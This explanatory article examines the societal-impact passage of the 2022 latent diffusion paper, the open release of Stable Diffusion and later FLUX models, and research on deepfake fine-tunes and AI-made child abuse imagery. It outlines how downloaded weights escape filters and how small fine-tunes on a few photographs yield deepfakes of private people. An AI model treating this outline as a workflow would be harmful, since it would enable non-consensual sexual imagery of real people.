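# The Societal Impact Section of the Latent Diffusion Paper (Rombach et al., 2022) and the Open Release of Stable Diffusion

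## The paper and its passage on societal impact

Latent diffusion is a method of generating images with a neural network. It underlies Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone has been able to download since August 2022. Five researchers described the method in a paper first posted in December 2021. Near the end, they included a few short paragraphs, called "the passage" from here on, about how cheaper image generation might affect society. The passage fills less than half a page and covers wider access, deepfakes, leakage of training data and bias. It is of interest mainly because it is the researchers' own published account of the risks from shortly before people began running their work on home computers.

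The research came mainly from Björn Ommer's computer vision group, which publishes its code under the name CompVis. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach et al., 2021) lists its authors at Heidelberg University and Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, except for Patrick Esser, who had joined Runway, which makes AI tools for video and image editing. They presented the paper at CVPR, the largest yearly computer vision conference, in New Orleans in June 2022. Rombach and colleagues call it "LDM & Stable Diffusion" on the group's page for the paper, so they evidently regard the later model as the same piece of work.

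### How latent diffusion works

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise from them. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. Once the network can do this at every noise level, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image remains.

The leading models of 2021 did this directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues wrote that training the most powerful ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single Nvidia V100 processor. Generating images was also slow, because the network had to run 25 to 1,000 times for each one. Producing 50,000 images took about five days on one newer A100 processor, or nearly nine seconds per image.

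Most of the bits in a digital image record fine detail that a viewer barely notices, and a diffusion model that works on pixels must process all of them at every step. Rombach et al. therefore split the work between two networks.

The first component is an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder turns an image x into a small grid of numbers z = E(x), called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into an image that looks almost the same as x. In the configuration that Stable Diffusion later used, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each remaining position. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, while its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. The autoencoder needs training only once and can then be used with many different generators. Part of that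 training is adversarial, meaning that another network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, patch by patch, while the autoencoder learns to produce images that the other network mistakes for real. This keeps the rebuilt images sharp. The passage also mentions adversarial training in its remarks on bias.

Diffusion then takes place on the latents. The program picks a step t at random out of 1,000 and mixes the latent with noise ε,

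zₜ = αₜz + σₜε,

where αₜ falls and σₜ rises as t grows, so that late steps are almost pure noise. The second network, ε_θ, receives zₜ and t and predicts ε. Training reduces its average squared error over images, noise and steps:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t)‖² ].

A pixel model uses the same formula with x in place of z. To make a new image, the program fills a latent-sized grid with noise, uses the network to remove the noise step by step, and passes the result through the decoder once.

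The model takes in text through cross-attention. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, turns the caption into a series of vectors. At each position in the latent, the image network computes how well that position matches each caption vector, then mixes in the vectors, weighted by how well they match. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q is computed from the image and K and V from the caption. The paper's final text-to-image model has 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image-caption pairs that the nonprofit LAION gathered from the web.

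Working with 48 times fewer values reduces computation by less than a factor of 48, because the network does a good deal of computation at each position however few positions there are, and the encoder and decoder add some of their own. Rombach and colleagues measured the gain on inpainting, which fills a masked part of a picture with new content, using a milder compression by a factor of four in each direction. One pass through the training data took 20.66 hours with pixels and at most 7.66 hours with latents, a speed-up of at least 2.7 times. Drawing samples at 512 × 512 was almost five times faster. Image quality also improved, with an FID of 24.74 for the pixel model and between 15 and 16 for the latent models. FID measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better.

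Rombach and colleagues report that their model took 271 V100 days to train on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 916 for the pixel-based model ADM, at about the same FID. They also tested six levels of compression, from none to a factor of 32 in both height and width. Training was slow with little or no compression. At a factor of 32, the autoencoder discarded too much information, and image quality stopped improving early. Factors of four and eight worked best.

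These are large savings for a research group, but 271 V100 days still cost far more than a private person can afford. For most people, cheaper training would have changed little unless someone who had paid for it also published the weights, as Rombach et al. did.

### Access as the aim of the paper

The first benefit the passage names, wider access, is also the reason Rombach and colleagues give for the whole project. In a subsection of the introduction headed "Democratizing High-Resolution Image Synthesis", they object that only a small fraction of the field has the computing power to train such models, and that the training leaves "a huge carbon footprint". They see reducing the demand for computation without losing quality as the key to access.

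Rombach and colleagues end their list of contributions with the release of pretrained diffusion models and autoencoders, free to download from the group's code page. In the December 2021 version, they opened that list by calling the work a step towards "democratizing" research on diffusion models (the quotation marks are theirs). Later versions drop that clause but keep the heading. In these pages, "access" mostly means access for researchers, though "users in general" are mentioned once. The passage on societal impact does not distinguish between researchers and other users.

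### The passage, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph describes generative models of images as "a double-edged sword". Rombach and colleagues write that these models have creative uses, and that methods like theirs could "democratize" exploration of the technology by cutting the cost of training and use. They also write that it becomes easier to make and spread manipulated data, misinformation and spam. They treat misuse as a consequence of the same drop in cost that they present as their achievement, rather than as an accident that better engineering would remove.

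The paper then singles out deepfakes, the deliberate manipulation of images, as a common problem and adds that women "are disproportionately affected". It cites a talk by Emily Denton, an AI ethics researcher, and *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, an article on deepfakes and free speech by the law professors Mary Anne Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman. The paper gives no figures and does not mention sexual images. Only the title of the law article indicates that the passage refers to sexual deepfakes.

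The paper contains more evidence on manipulation than the passage uses. Inpainting can alter photographs, and the paper demonstrates its largest inpainting model by removing objects from scenes. Rombach and colleagues also ran a user study in which participants saw an original photograph beside a version that the model had partly filled in, and chose the one they preferred. Participants chose the model's version 21 per cent of the time, against 13.6 per cent for LaMa, a rival inpainting system. The figure would be about 50 per cent if they could see no difference, so the altered images were not yet good enough to pass beside the originals. People who see a manipulated picture online usually don't have the original for comparison, and the study did not test that case.

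In the second paragraph of the April 2022 text, Rombach and colleagues write that generative models can reveal their training data, which is a serious concern when the data contain personal or sensitive information and were collected without the explicit consent of the people concerned. They leave open how far this problem extends to diffusion models of images. The two papers they cite study other kinds of generative model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the text model GPT-2 to repeat parts of its training text word for word. In a 2021 paper on identity leakage, Patrick Tinsley and colleagues found that the invented faces produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator, can carry traces of real people's identities.

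The caution was reasonable because neither group had examined a diffusion model. Rombach and colleagues did a small check of their own, showing generated pictures from their face and church models beside the ten most similar real ones so that readers could look for copies by eye. The paper has no such comparison for the text-to-image model, whose training data came unsorted from the web. Researchers later found that Stable Diffusion could reproduce training images.

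In the third paragraph, the authors write that deep learning tends to "reproduce or exacerbate biases" already present in data, and they cite three papers. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros (2011) showed that each image collection has its own bias, and Niharika Jain and colleagues (2020) showed that GANs can worsen bias in face data. The third paper is *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models* (2020), by Esser, Rombach and Ommer, three of the latent diffusion paper's five authors. They built a network that separates what several image collections have in common from what is peculiar to each. It could redraw a face as it would look in each collection, which makes each collection's bias visible, and they used it to show that generative models copy the social biases of their data. The discussion of bias is the only part of the passage that rests on the authors' own research.

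In the rest of the paragraph, Rombach and colleagues say that diffusion models cover the variety in their training data better than GANs do, and the paper's results support this. On pictures of churches, they report a recall (roughly, the share of the real variety that a generator can reproduce) of 0.52, against 0.44 for a recent GAN. But their system also contains the adversarially trained autoencoder, and they say that how far the combination "misrepresents the data" is an open research question.

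The reassurance is limited for two reasons. First, a model that reproduces a lopsided collection perfectly will be lopsided too. Second, the advantage in coverage shrinks under guidance, a setting that pushes the model to follow its label or prompt more closely. On ImageNet, guidance improved the FID from 10.56 to 3.60, but recall fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Guidance also gave by far the best scores in the text-to-image tests, so people who want good pictures will tend to turn it on and lose some variety.

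The last paragraph is a single sentence that refers the reader to Denton's talk, *Ethical Considerations of Generative AI*, for a fuller discussion. Denton gave the talk in 2021 at a CVPR workshop on AI for content creation. The passage also cites it earlier, for the claim about women.

### Three versions of the text

The passage differs between versions of the paper, so anyone quoting it should say which version they are using. In December 2021 it was in section 5, "Limitations & Societal Impact", and had three paragraphs. None of them covered training data, and the reference list did not include Carlini or Tinsley. Rombach and colleagues had added a paragraph on training data by April 2022. The change log in the April version lists new experiments, a new user study and some moved figures, but not the new paragraph.

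Two events in between could explain the addition. The authors had replaced their first text-to-image model, whose results they called preliminary, with the much larger one trained on LAION-400M. The paper had also gone through peer review at CVPR, where reviews were due on 14 January and decisions came out on 2 March. A reviewer may have asked for the paragraph, but this is a guess because CVPR keeps its reviews confidential.

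The version in the conference proceedings has no such section and goes straight from inpainting to the conclusion. Its reference list still includes the works by Denton, by Franks and Waldman, and by Carlini, along with Rombach and colleagues' own note on bias, each with a pointer to page 27. The printed paper has only twelve pages, so page 27 must be in the separate supplement, and the passage most probably moved there. The likely reason is lack of space, since the main text fills exactly eight pages, the CVPR limit. The official publication of the method therefore contains no discussion of its social effects, while the free copy that most people download does.

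### Why a computer vision paper had such a passage

CVPR had only just begun to ask for a discussion of societal impact in 2022. Its *Author Guidelines* for that year list new guidance on discussing negative societal impact and limitations, and the organisers acknowledge there that neighbouring conferences had introduced such guidance earlier. In its ethics guidelines, CVPR "strongly" encouraged authors to discuss the social consequences of their work in concrete terms. In its *Reviewer Guidelines*, it told reviewers to check that papers discussed both limitations and negative societal impact. The heading of the paper's section 5 names both topics.

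These rules were modeled on those of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues (2022), who studied its impact statements, NeurIPS first required a broader impact statement in 2020. A year later it made the statement optional, narrowed it to negative effects, and added a checklist and an ethics review. CVPR adapted its own guidelines from the softer 2021 version and was still using a later version of them in 2024.

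Papers for the 2022 conference were due on 16 November 2021, so the authors submitted theirs under the new guidance. A careful group would have written a passage like this anyway, so its existence is weak evidence of how worried the authors were. Its content is better evidence. CVPR had asked authors to be concrete, and the passage is only partly so. In the bias paragraph, the authors ask a precise question about this particular architecture, and in the paragraph on training data they admit a specific gap in knowledge. Their sentences on misuse, however, would fit almost any image generator of the previous five years.

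### What the passage leaves out

The passage on societal impact does not mention copyright or artists. Its closest remark, about data collected without consent, concerns personal information. The passage does not address who owns a picture or what happens to an illustrator whose style a model can imitate, although one of the paper's sample prompts is for an oil painting of a space shuttle. The paper treats LAION-400M only as a source of training pairs. It does not discuss what a collection of that size, taken from the open web, might contain, and it does not mention images of child sexual abuse, either as something in the data or as something a user might try to produce.

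The passage also proposes no remedies, such as filtering the data, marking the output, restricting who may use the models or attaching conditions to their use. Part of the reason is that CVPR had asked authors to discuss harms, and a methods paper has little room for policy. A list of forbidden uses came only later, with the Stable Diffusion model card.

The silence about release is harder to attribute to genre, because Rombach and colleagues released trained models with the paper and count the release among their contributions. A few pages later, they observe that cheaper and more widely available generators make manipulation easier. They do not connect the two statements, and they do not say what they would need to know about deepfakes, leaked data or bias before publishing a model, or what finding would have made them withhold one.

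## How Stable Diffusion was released, and the argument over open weights

Stable Diffusion was developed directly from the text-to-image model in the April 2022 version of the paper. In August, Esser (2022) published code in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* that still had an option named after LAION-400M, the earlier model's training data. People who had installed the earlier latent diffusion software could update it instead of starting again.

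The new model needed far more computing power than a university group normally has. Stability AI, a London start-up run by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, provided it. In LMU Munich's press release *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Björn Ommer credits the extra computing power and training examples with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser led the work. They trained the model on pictures with English captions from LAION-5B, a much larger successor to LAION-400M. In the later stages they kept only pictures that a program scored as attractive and unlikely to carry a watermark. These filters were meant to select for quality, and adult material stayed in the data.

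According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, training version 1 took 150,000 hours on A100 processors, or about 24 days with 256 running at once. That is 23 times as many processor-days as the latent diffusion paper's ImageNet model took, and on a faster chip. The card estimates the emissions at 11,250 kg of carbon dioxide. The paper had criticized the carbon footprint of other people's models.

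Many gaming computers could run the finished model, which needed 6.9 GB of memory on the graphics card according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Almost no one could train such a model themselves, so ordinary people got access only because the developers gave away the weights.

### The release in August 2022

The weights went to researchers first. The French news site ActuIA dates this stage to 10 August and puts the number of recipients at about 1,000. A day later Esser wrote on Twitter that researchers could request the weights and that a more permissive release was being prepared (the post appears in The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*). Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. It said this had yielded "numerous insights"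 but did not say what they were or what finding would have delayed the public release.

The restriction to researchers held for about a week. The AI Incident Database's *deepfaked celebrities* entry, dated 17 August, records that the model had reportedly leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The public release followed on 22 August. Esser and Stability AI had both announced that plan before the leak, so the leak cannot have been the reason for it, though it may have affected the timing. The leak did show that limiting access gives little protection once a thousand people have a file they can copy.

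### The licence, the model card and the classifier

The researchers' four-sentence licence reserved all rights, limited the weights to research, and forbade recipients to share them or to distribute harmful images made with them. In the notes accompanying the code, the developers called this stage "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication".

On 22 August Esser replaced it with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which its drafters had adapted from the licence of BLOOM, a language model. The new licence gives everyone a free, perpetual and irrevocable right to use, alter and share the model, including for profit. In return, users must accept eleven restrictions and impose them on anyone they pass the model to. They may not use it to break the law, exploit minors, harass people or spread verifiably false content to harm others. Some of the other restrictions fit a language model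 better. For example, the licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or predict who will commit a crime, which few people would ask an image generator to do.

Under the licence, the developers also reserve the right to restrict misuse remotely, and users agree to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Both clauses are hard to enforce against someone who keeps a copy on a private computer, because the developers cannot see how that person uses it. A licence of this kind works best against companies and websites that operate publicly and have assets or a reputation to lose.

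Rombach and Esser wrote the model card, which describes the model's intended uses and known limits. They took its section on misuse from the card of DALL-E Mini, an earlier and much cruder image generator, and added a note that it "applies in the same way" to their model. That claim is doubtful for fakes, because more convincing fakes do more damage. The borrowed list includes impersonating people without their consent. Its only item on sexual content concerns the consent of people who might see the picture, not the consent of the person shown.

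The card and the licence also differ on what the model is for. In the card, CompVis describe it as "intended for research purposes only", though they count making artworks and working on creative tools as possible research, while the licence allows commercial use. The notes published with the code acknowledge that commercial use is permitted, but advise against using the weights in products without further safety mechanisms and call them "research artifacts". Legally, the licence prevails. Although it was, in its own words, "informed" by the card, it imposes only the restrictions it lists, so "research purposes only" is advice. Stability AI was already promoting its own image service, DreamStudio, in the post that announced the release.

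The third safeguard was a classifier that checked finished pictures and blocked those it classed as explicit. Stability AI said it was meant to remove images the user might not want, which makes it closer to a preference than a barrier. The company also said people could readily adjust it, and anyone running the model on their own machine could remove it. The sampling script also added an invisible watermark to help others recognise the pictures as machine-made.

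The table compares these measures with the four concerns in the passage.

| Concern in the passage | Licence | Model card | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images and misinformation | Forbids false content meant to harm others | Lists misinformation as misuse | Invisible watermark |
| Deepfakes, especially of women | Forbids harassment and defamation; no mention of sexual images of adults | Lists impersonation without consent | Classifier for explicit images |
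| Leakage of training data | Forbids spreading personal information that can harm someone | Admits some memorization | None |
| Bias | Forbids discriminatory uses | Admits bias | None |

Nearly all of these measures act on the user or the finished picture. That makes some sense for misinformation and deepfakes, where a person decides to do harm. But leaked data and bias come from training, and rules for users cannot remove them from the weights. The card does report what the developers had found on both problems in this particular model, whereas the passage could only raise the possibility. The card and the licence are vaguer than the passage about deepfakes, since neither says that women are the main targets. The card also covers copyright, which the passage left out, by listing the sharing of copyrighted material in breach of the material's terms as misuse.

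### The argument over the launch

Ommer first argued for openness in terms of creativity, saying in the September 2022 press release that the model "removes a barrier to ordinary people expressing their creativity", since it required neither artistic talent nor special hardware. By the following summer he was talking more about power. Google and Meta had kept their image generators closed, citing pornography and fake news. Ommer replied in LMU Munich's *Structures in the fog* (2023) that this reasoning, taken further, would leave the research to a handful of technology companies. He also argued that software improves when many people can build on open code.

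That article attributes the model's release to a wish to democratize the technology, which was also the paper's stated aim. It does not mention the passage on societal impact. The paper's aim clearly carried over to the product, but any influence of the passage's warnings on the release can only be inferred.

Mostaque put the argument about power more bluntly. He told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in an interview for a column that the Taipei Times carried, that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models. He expected 99 per cent of users to have good intentions. He also said that fake images were coming anyway and that people would learn to distrust what they saw. He told The Decoder that open access would let the community develop countermeasures, and he called the caution of many AI enthusiasts paternalistic.

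Olson agreed that a few monopolists should not be the gatekeepers of AI, but she objected to the word "democratizing". Democracy depends on governance, she wrote, and she saw little oversight of Stable Diffusion beyond the several thousand developers and supporters who, according to Mostaque, had discussed on the chat service Discord when it would be safe to release. She had used the model to make pictures of Boris Johnson dancing with a young woman and of the Palace of Westminster on fire. Most of her pictures of Johnson and of the actor Tom Cruise looked fake, but a few might have fooled a gullible viewer. She noted that a skilled Photoshop user could do better, but Stable Diffusion was free and needed hardly any skill. TechCrunch had made a similar point before the public release, warning that even unconvincing fakes of public figures open "a large can of worms" (quoted in ETCentric's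 *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022).

The arguments for openness support somewhat different kinds of release. A hosted service can let ordinary people make pictures while its weights stay private, as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did. Access limited to researchers would allow much of the research, although the leak suggests that such an arrangement may not last. Only the argument against control by a few firms requires that anyone be able to obtain the weights. Mostaque's claim that fakes were inevitable is weaker support for this particular release, because few organisations could afford the training, and both Google and OpenAI had declined to publish their models. Someone else would probably have released one eventually, as Olson herself conceded, but perhaps at another time and with other safeguards.

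The most forceful criticism came from Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California. In September 2022 she wrote to the US national security adviser and the head of the White House science office about what she called an "unsafe release" (Vote Smart has archived the full letter). Eshoo cited pictures of violently beaten Asian women that had appeared in chat rooms, and pornography on 4chan, some of it showing real people. She also quoted a message in which Mostaque told users to make offensive images on their own hardware once the model was released. She asked the government to consider export controls, which already cover some technical data with both civilian and dangerous uses.

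Eshoo's charge that Stability AI took "no discernable steps" against misuse before the release is overstated, since she mentions the licence and the classifier in the same letter. She had a stronger case in saying that nobody could know how much illegal material people were making, because they were making it on their own computers. Export controls would have come too late for this model. Mostaque had told Olson in August that developers in Russia had already replicated it. The proposal makes more sense for later models, and Eshoo did ask for action on similar releases.

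Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO, answered her in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana argued that the law should punish people who misuse a general-purpose tool rather than restrict the tool, as it does with Photoshop and the internet. Khurana also wrote that new products had appeared within two months of the release, and that the same technology could help to detect illegal images. WOMBO stood to gain from cheap open models. The argument is weak on enforcement, because users must be found before they can be punished, and Stable Diffusion leaves its developers no record of who made a picture.

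### The dispute over version 1.5

In October 2022 Runway, Esser's employer, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, the website that hosted the earlier weights. Stability AI asked the site to take it down. Hugging Face staff member julien-c announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI had described the model as a leak of its intellectual property, and invited both sides to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive replied that the new version continued the latent diffusion research, that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, and that there had been no breach. He thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request and Hugging Face closed the matter.

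A university group, two companies and several volunteer communities had contributed to Stable Diffusion, and the dispute shows that they did not agree on who could decide to publish the next version. This matters for safety as well as ownership, because when several parties hold the weights, whether they are released depends on the party most willing to publish.

Stability AI also changed how it described its own part. In August 2022 it announced the public release as its own and said that the model had been trained on "our" cluster. In May 2023 it told a House subcommittee, in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, that it had "collaborated with research partners" on the release. In March 2024 it told a US government agency, in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that CompVis had released version 1.0 and Runway version 1.5. It claimed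 to be the sole developer only from late 2022 onward. Stability AI had good reason to credit CompVis and Runway, but a reader of its August announcements would have expected it to take responsibility for the release.

### Filtering the data for version 2.0

By November 2022 Rombach was working at Stability AI and leading development with Katherine Crowson. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the developers used a detector from LAION to remove adult content from the training data. A copy of a version 2 model card, on Microsoft's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 inpainting* page, gives the cut-off as a score of 0.1 for the likelihood that a picture is unsafe, and calls this "conservative". This was the developers' first attempt to limit what the model could learn, since version 1 had relied on terms of use and checks on finished pictures.

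Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque explained the filtering to users by saying the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because a model capable of both was a recipe for disaster. Many users called the filtering censorship. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Mostaque answers that no critic had given a good reason for publishing a model trained on both, and that users could still fine-tune the new one on adult material. The second answer may have calmed some protesters, but with it Mostaque also conceded that filtering limits an open model only until someone trains it further.

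The strict cut-off also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them. In December Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had listened to its users. The new setting still removed adult content, but with fewer false alarms. Version 1 remained available under an irrevocable licence, so people who disliked the filtered models could keep using it.

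### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX

In 2024 Rombach and other developers of latent diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. The company still publishes weights. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* makes that model free only for non-commercial use outside production, whereas the 2022 licence let companies use Stable Diffusion without paying.

Black Forest Labs described its approach to the next generation, *FLUX.2* (2025), as "open core". It offers the [pro] and [flex] models only as hosted services, and publishes the weights of the 32-billion-parameter [dev] model, with a separate licence for commercial use. A smaller series, [klein], followed. Its 4-billion-parameter models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that does not limit what people use the software for. The smallest FLUX.2 models therefore have fewer legal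 restrictions on use than Stable Diffusion did.

The company has been less open about its data. Stable Diffusion's model card named the datasets and linked to a tool for searching them. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev]. In a public summary for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs (2026) says it used more than a billion images and describes the datasets in general terms, including "safety-filtered" and synthetic ones.

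Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced another set of open weights in October 2026, for a model with 5.6 billion parameters. According to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the model can run with as little as 8 GB of graphics memory, about what Stable Diffusion needed in 2022. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from 3 December, offers the company's newest model as a hosted service rather than a free download, and invites companies to license FLUX weights.

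The safety measures have changed more than the licences. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material online, announced in March 2025 that Black Forest Labs had joined it (IWF, 2025). In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs says that it removes known abuse material and several kinds of nude and pornographic images before training, then fine-tunes each model to suppress what remains. It requires users of its most capable open models to run filters, and it asks websites to take down services that misuse its models.

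Black Forest Labs also paid an outside firm, Cinder, to test five FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts before their release. Human reviewers looked for sexual images of identifiable people and of children. The company reports that its models produced such images less than a tenth as often as other popular open models, and that fine-tuning had cut the rate by 77 to 98 per cent from earlier stages of the same models. These are the company's own figures, but they are much more specific than anything its founders published about Stable Diffusion in 2022. The test did not cover models that users had altered, and the freedom to alter a model is the main thing that open weights add. The company expects its safeguards to make harmful alterations harder but has not measured by how much.

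Rombach defended open models before G7 leaders in June 2026. In the speech, which appears in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach repeated the 2022 argument that closed development would leave the world dependent on a handful of firms. Rombach also said that people can misuse or modify open models to make "deeply harmful content", and that such models are difficult to withdraw after release. The 2021 paper had not connected open weights with misuse. Rombach asked governments for safety tools, evaluation standards and "targeted regulation".

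## Deepfakes and other abusive images made with open models

Later evidence supports what Rombach and colleagues wrote about deepfakes of women much better than what they wrote about misinformation.

The 4chan deepfakes appeared before Stable Diffusion's public release. Within days of the release, Reddit closed forums that people had set up for sexual images made with the model. The closures removed a place to post the images, but the people who had made them still had the software on their own computers.

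### Why downloadable weights change the problem

The operator of a hosted service can try to stop people from making fake pictures by filtering requests, checking the results, keeping records and closing accounts, but downloaded weights have no operator to do this. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt note in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that filters often fail with open models because users can run them on their own devices without restrictions.

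Users can also train the weights further, which is called fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion learned what many celebrities look like from its training data, but it can't draw a private person whose pictures weren't in that data unless someone fine-tunes it on photographs of that person. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust their effect. Hawkins and colleagues found a tutorial whose creator promised results in 15 minutes, and models whose makers said they had needed only about 20 photographs, which is no more than many private people have of themselves online.

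The resulting file is small, easy to share and usable offline. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that deleting it from a website therefore does not affect the copies people already have. The base models are just as hard to withdraw. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the abuse of online services, urged legitimate websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, Fortune (2023) reported. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 in August 2024. Others uploaded a replacement, and around the end of 2024 version 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

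### Counting deepfake models

Researchers cannot count the images people make on private computers, so Hawkins and colleagues counted models. They began with Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned image generators, and collected the records of all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since Civitai opened in November 2022. An initial check showed that models with this tag were almost always intended to produce photorealistic images of a real person.

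Some of these people were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of those accounts had uploaded only one model, and one had uploaded 975.

The "Celebrity" tag does not show which base model someone used, so the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or FLUX in their names. They removed copies and rarely used models, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They classed 810 Stable Diffusion models and 1,271 FLUX models as deepfake generators. Judging by the names, 96 per cent of these depicted women, as did 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models. This evidence from the models supports what the passage said about women.

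These 2,081 models descend from Stable Diffusion or FLUX. Most of the other "Celebrity" models probably do too, since Civitai hosts very many Stable Diffusion variants, but the study did not establish this.

The number of models people used for sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages without clearly banning models that could make them, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit words. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models. Some of the 14.9 million downloads must have led to harmless pictures or none, and others to hundreds of abusive pictures each.

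Black Forest Labs, whose founders include inventors of latent diffusion, released FLUX.1 in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in the same month. By December, 44 per cent of the FLUX LoRA models in the Civitai sample were deepfake generators. The FLUX deepfake models on Civitai had 722,000 downloads in about four months, almost as many as the 759,000 for the Stable Diffusion ones, some of which had been there far longer.

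Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users soon uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face instead.

### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has tracked AI-made images of child sexual abuse since 2023. Its analysts examined 11,108 AI images shared on one dark web forum in a single month and found that 2,978 broke UK law (IWF, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*, 2023). In the first half of 2026, the IWF confirmed 6,310 illegal AI images from all sources, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025 (bdnews24, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed*, 2026). Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

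The 40 per cent rise is partly due to a low figure for 2025. The totals in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* imply that there were about 7,000 still images in 2024, compared with 4,586 in 2025. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 over the same period, and the charity's analysts had seen signs that offenders were moving from pictures to video. The number of still images is on course for a record in 2026, despite the fall in 2025.

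The counts also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* acknowledges that the true number for 2024 may have been higher, because analysts logged an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggested it was. AI images made up only 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* for 2025.

Children themselves are reporting more fakes. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of pictures the children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

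The published totals are not broken down by model, so nobody can say how many of these images came from Stable Diffusion or its descendants. The evidence of a link comes from what investigators have seen. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said in 2023 that the IWF believed offenders were making the images with open-source software they had downloaded and modified (quoted by CARE, a British Christian charity, 2023). The BBC named Stable Diffusion as a tool offenders used, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 fine-tuned models offered on one dark web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

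*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open diffusion models "a significant step-change" in misuse. That fits the accounts from 2023, when offenders had few other tools of this quality. The share of the 2026 images that comes from open image models is less clear, because offenders can now also use "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and chatbots that generate pictures.

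### Abuse material in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images, contained links to real images of child sexual abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched for them with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint changes little when a picture is resized or slightly edited. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes to find exact copies, looked for pictures similar to those already found, and used classifiers to find abuse images not yet in any database.

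The researchers did not view abuse images themselves. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the US clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. Thiel flagged 3,226 entries as suspected abuse material, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The search covered only part of the collection, which probably contained more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

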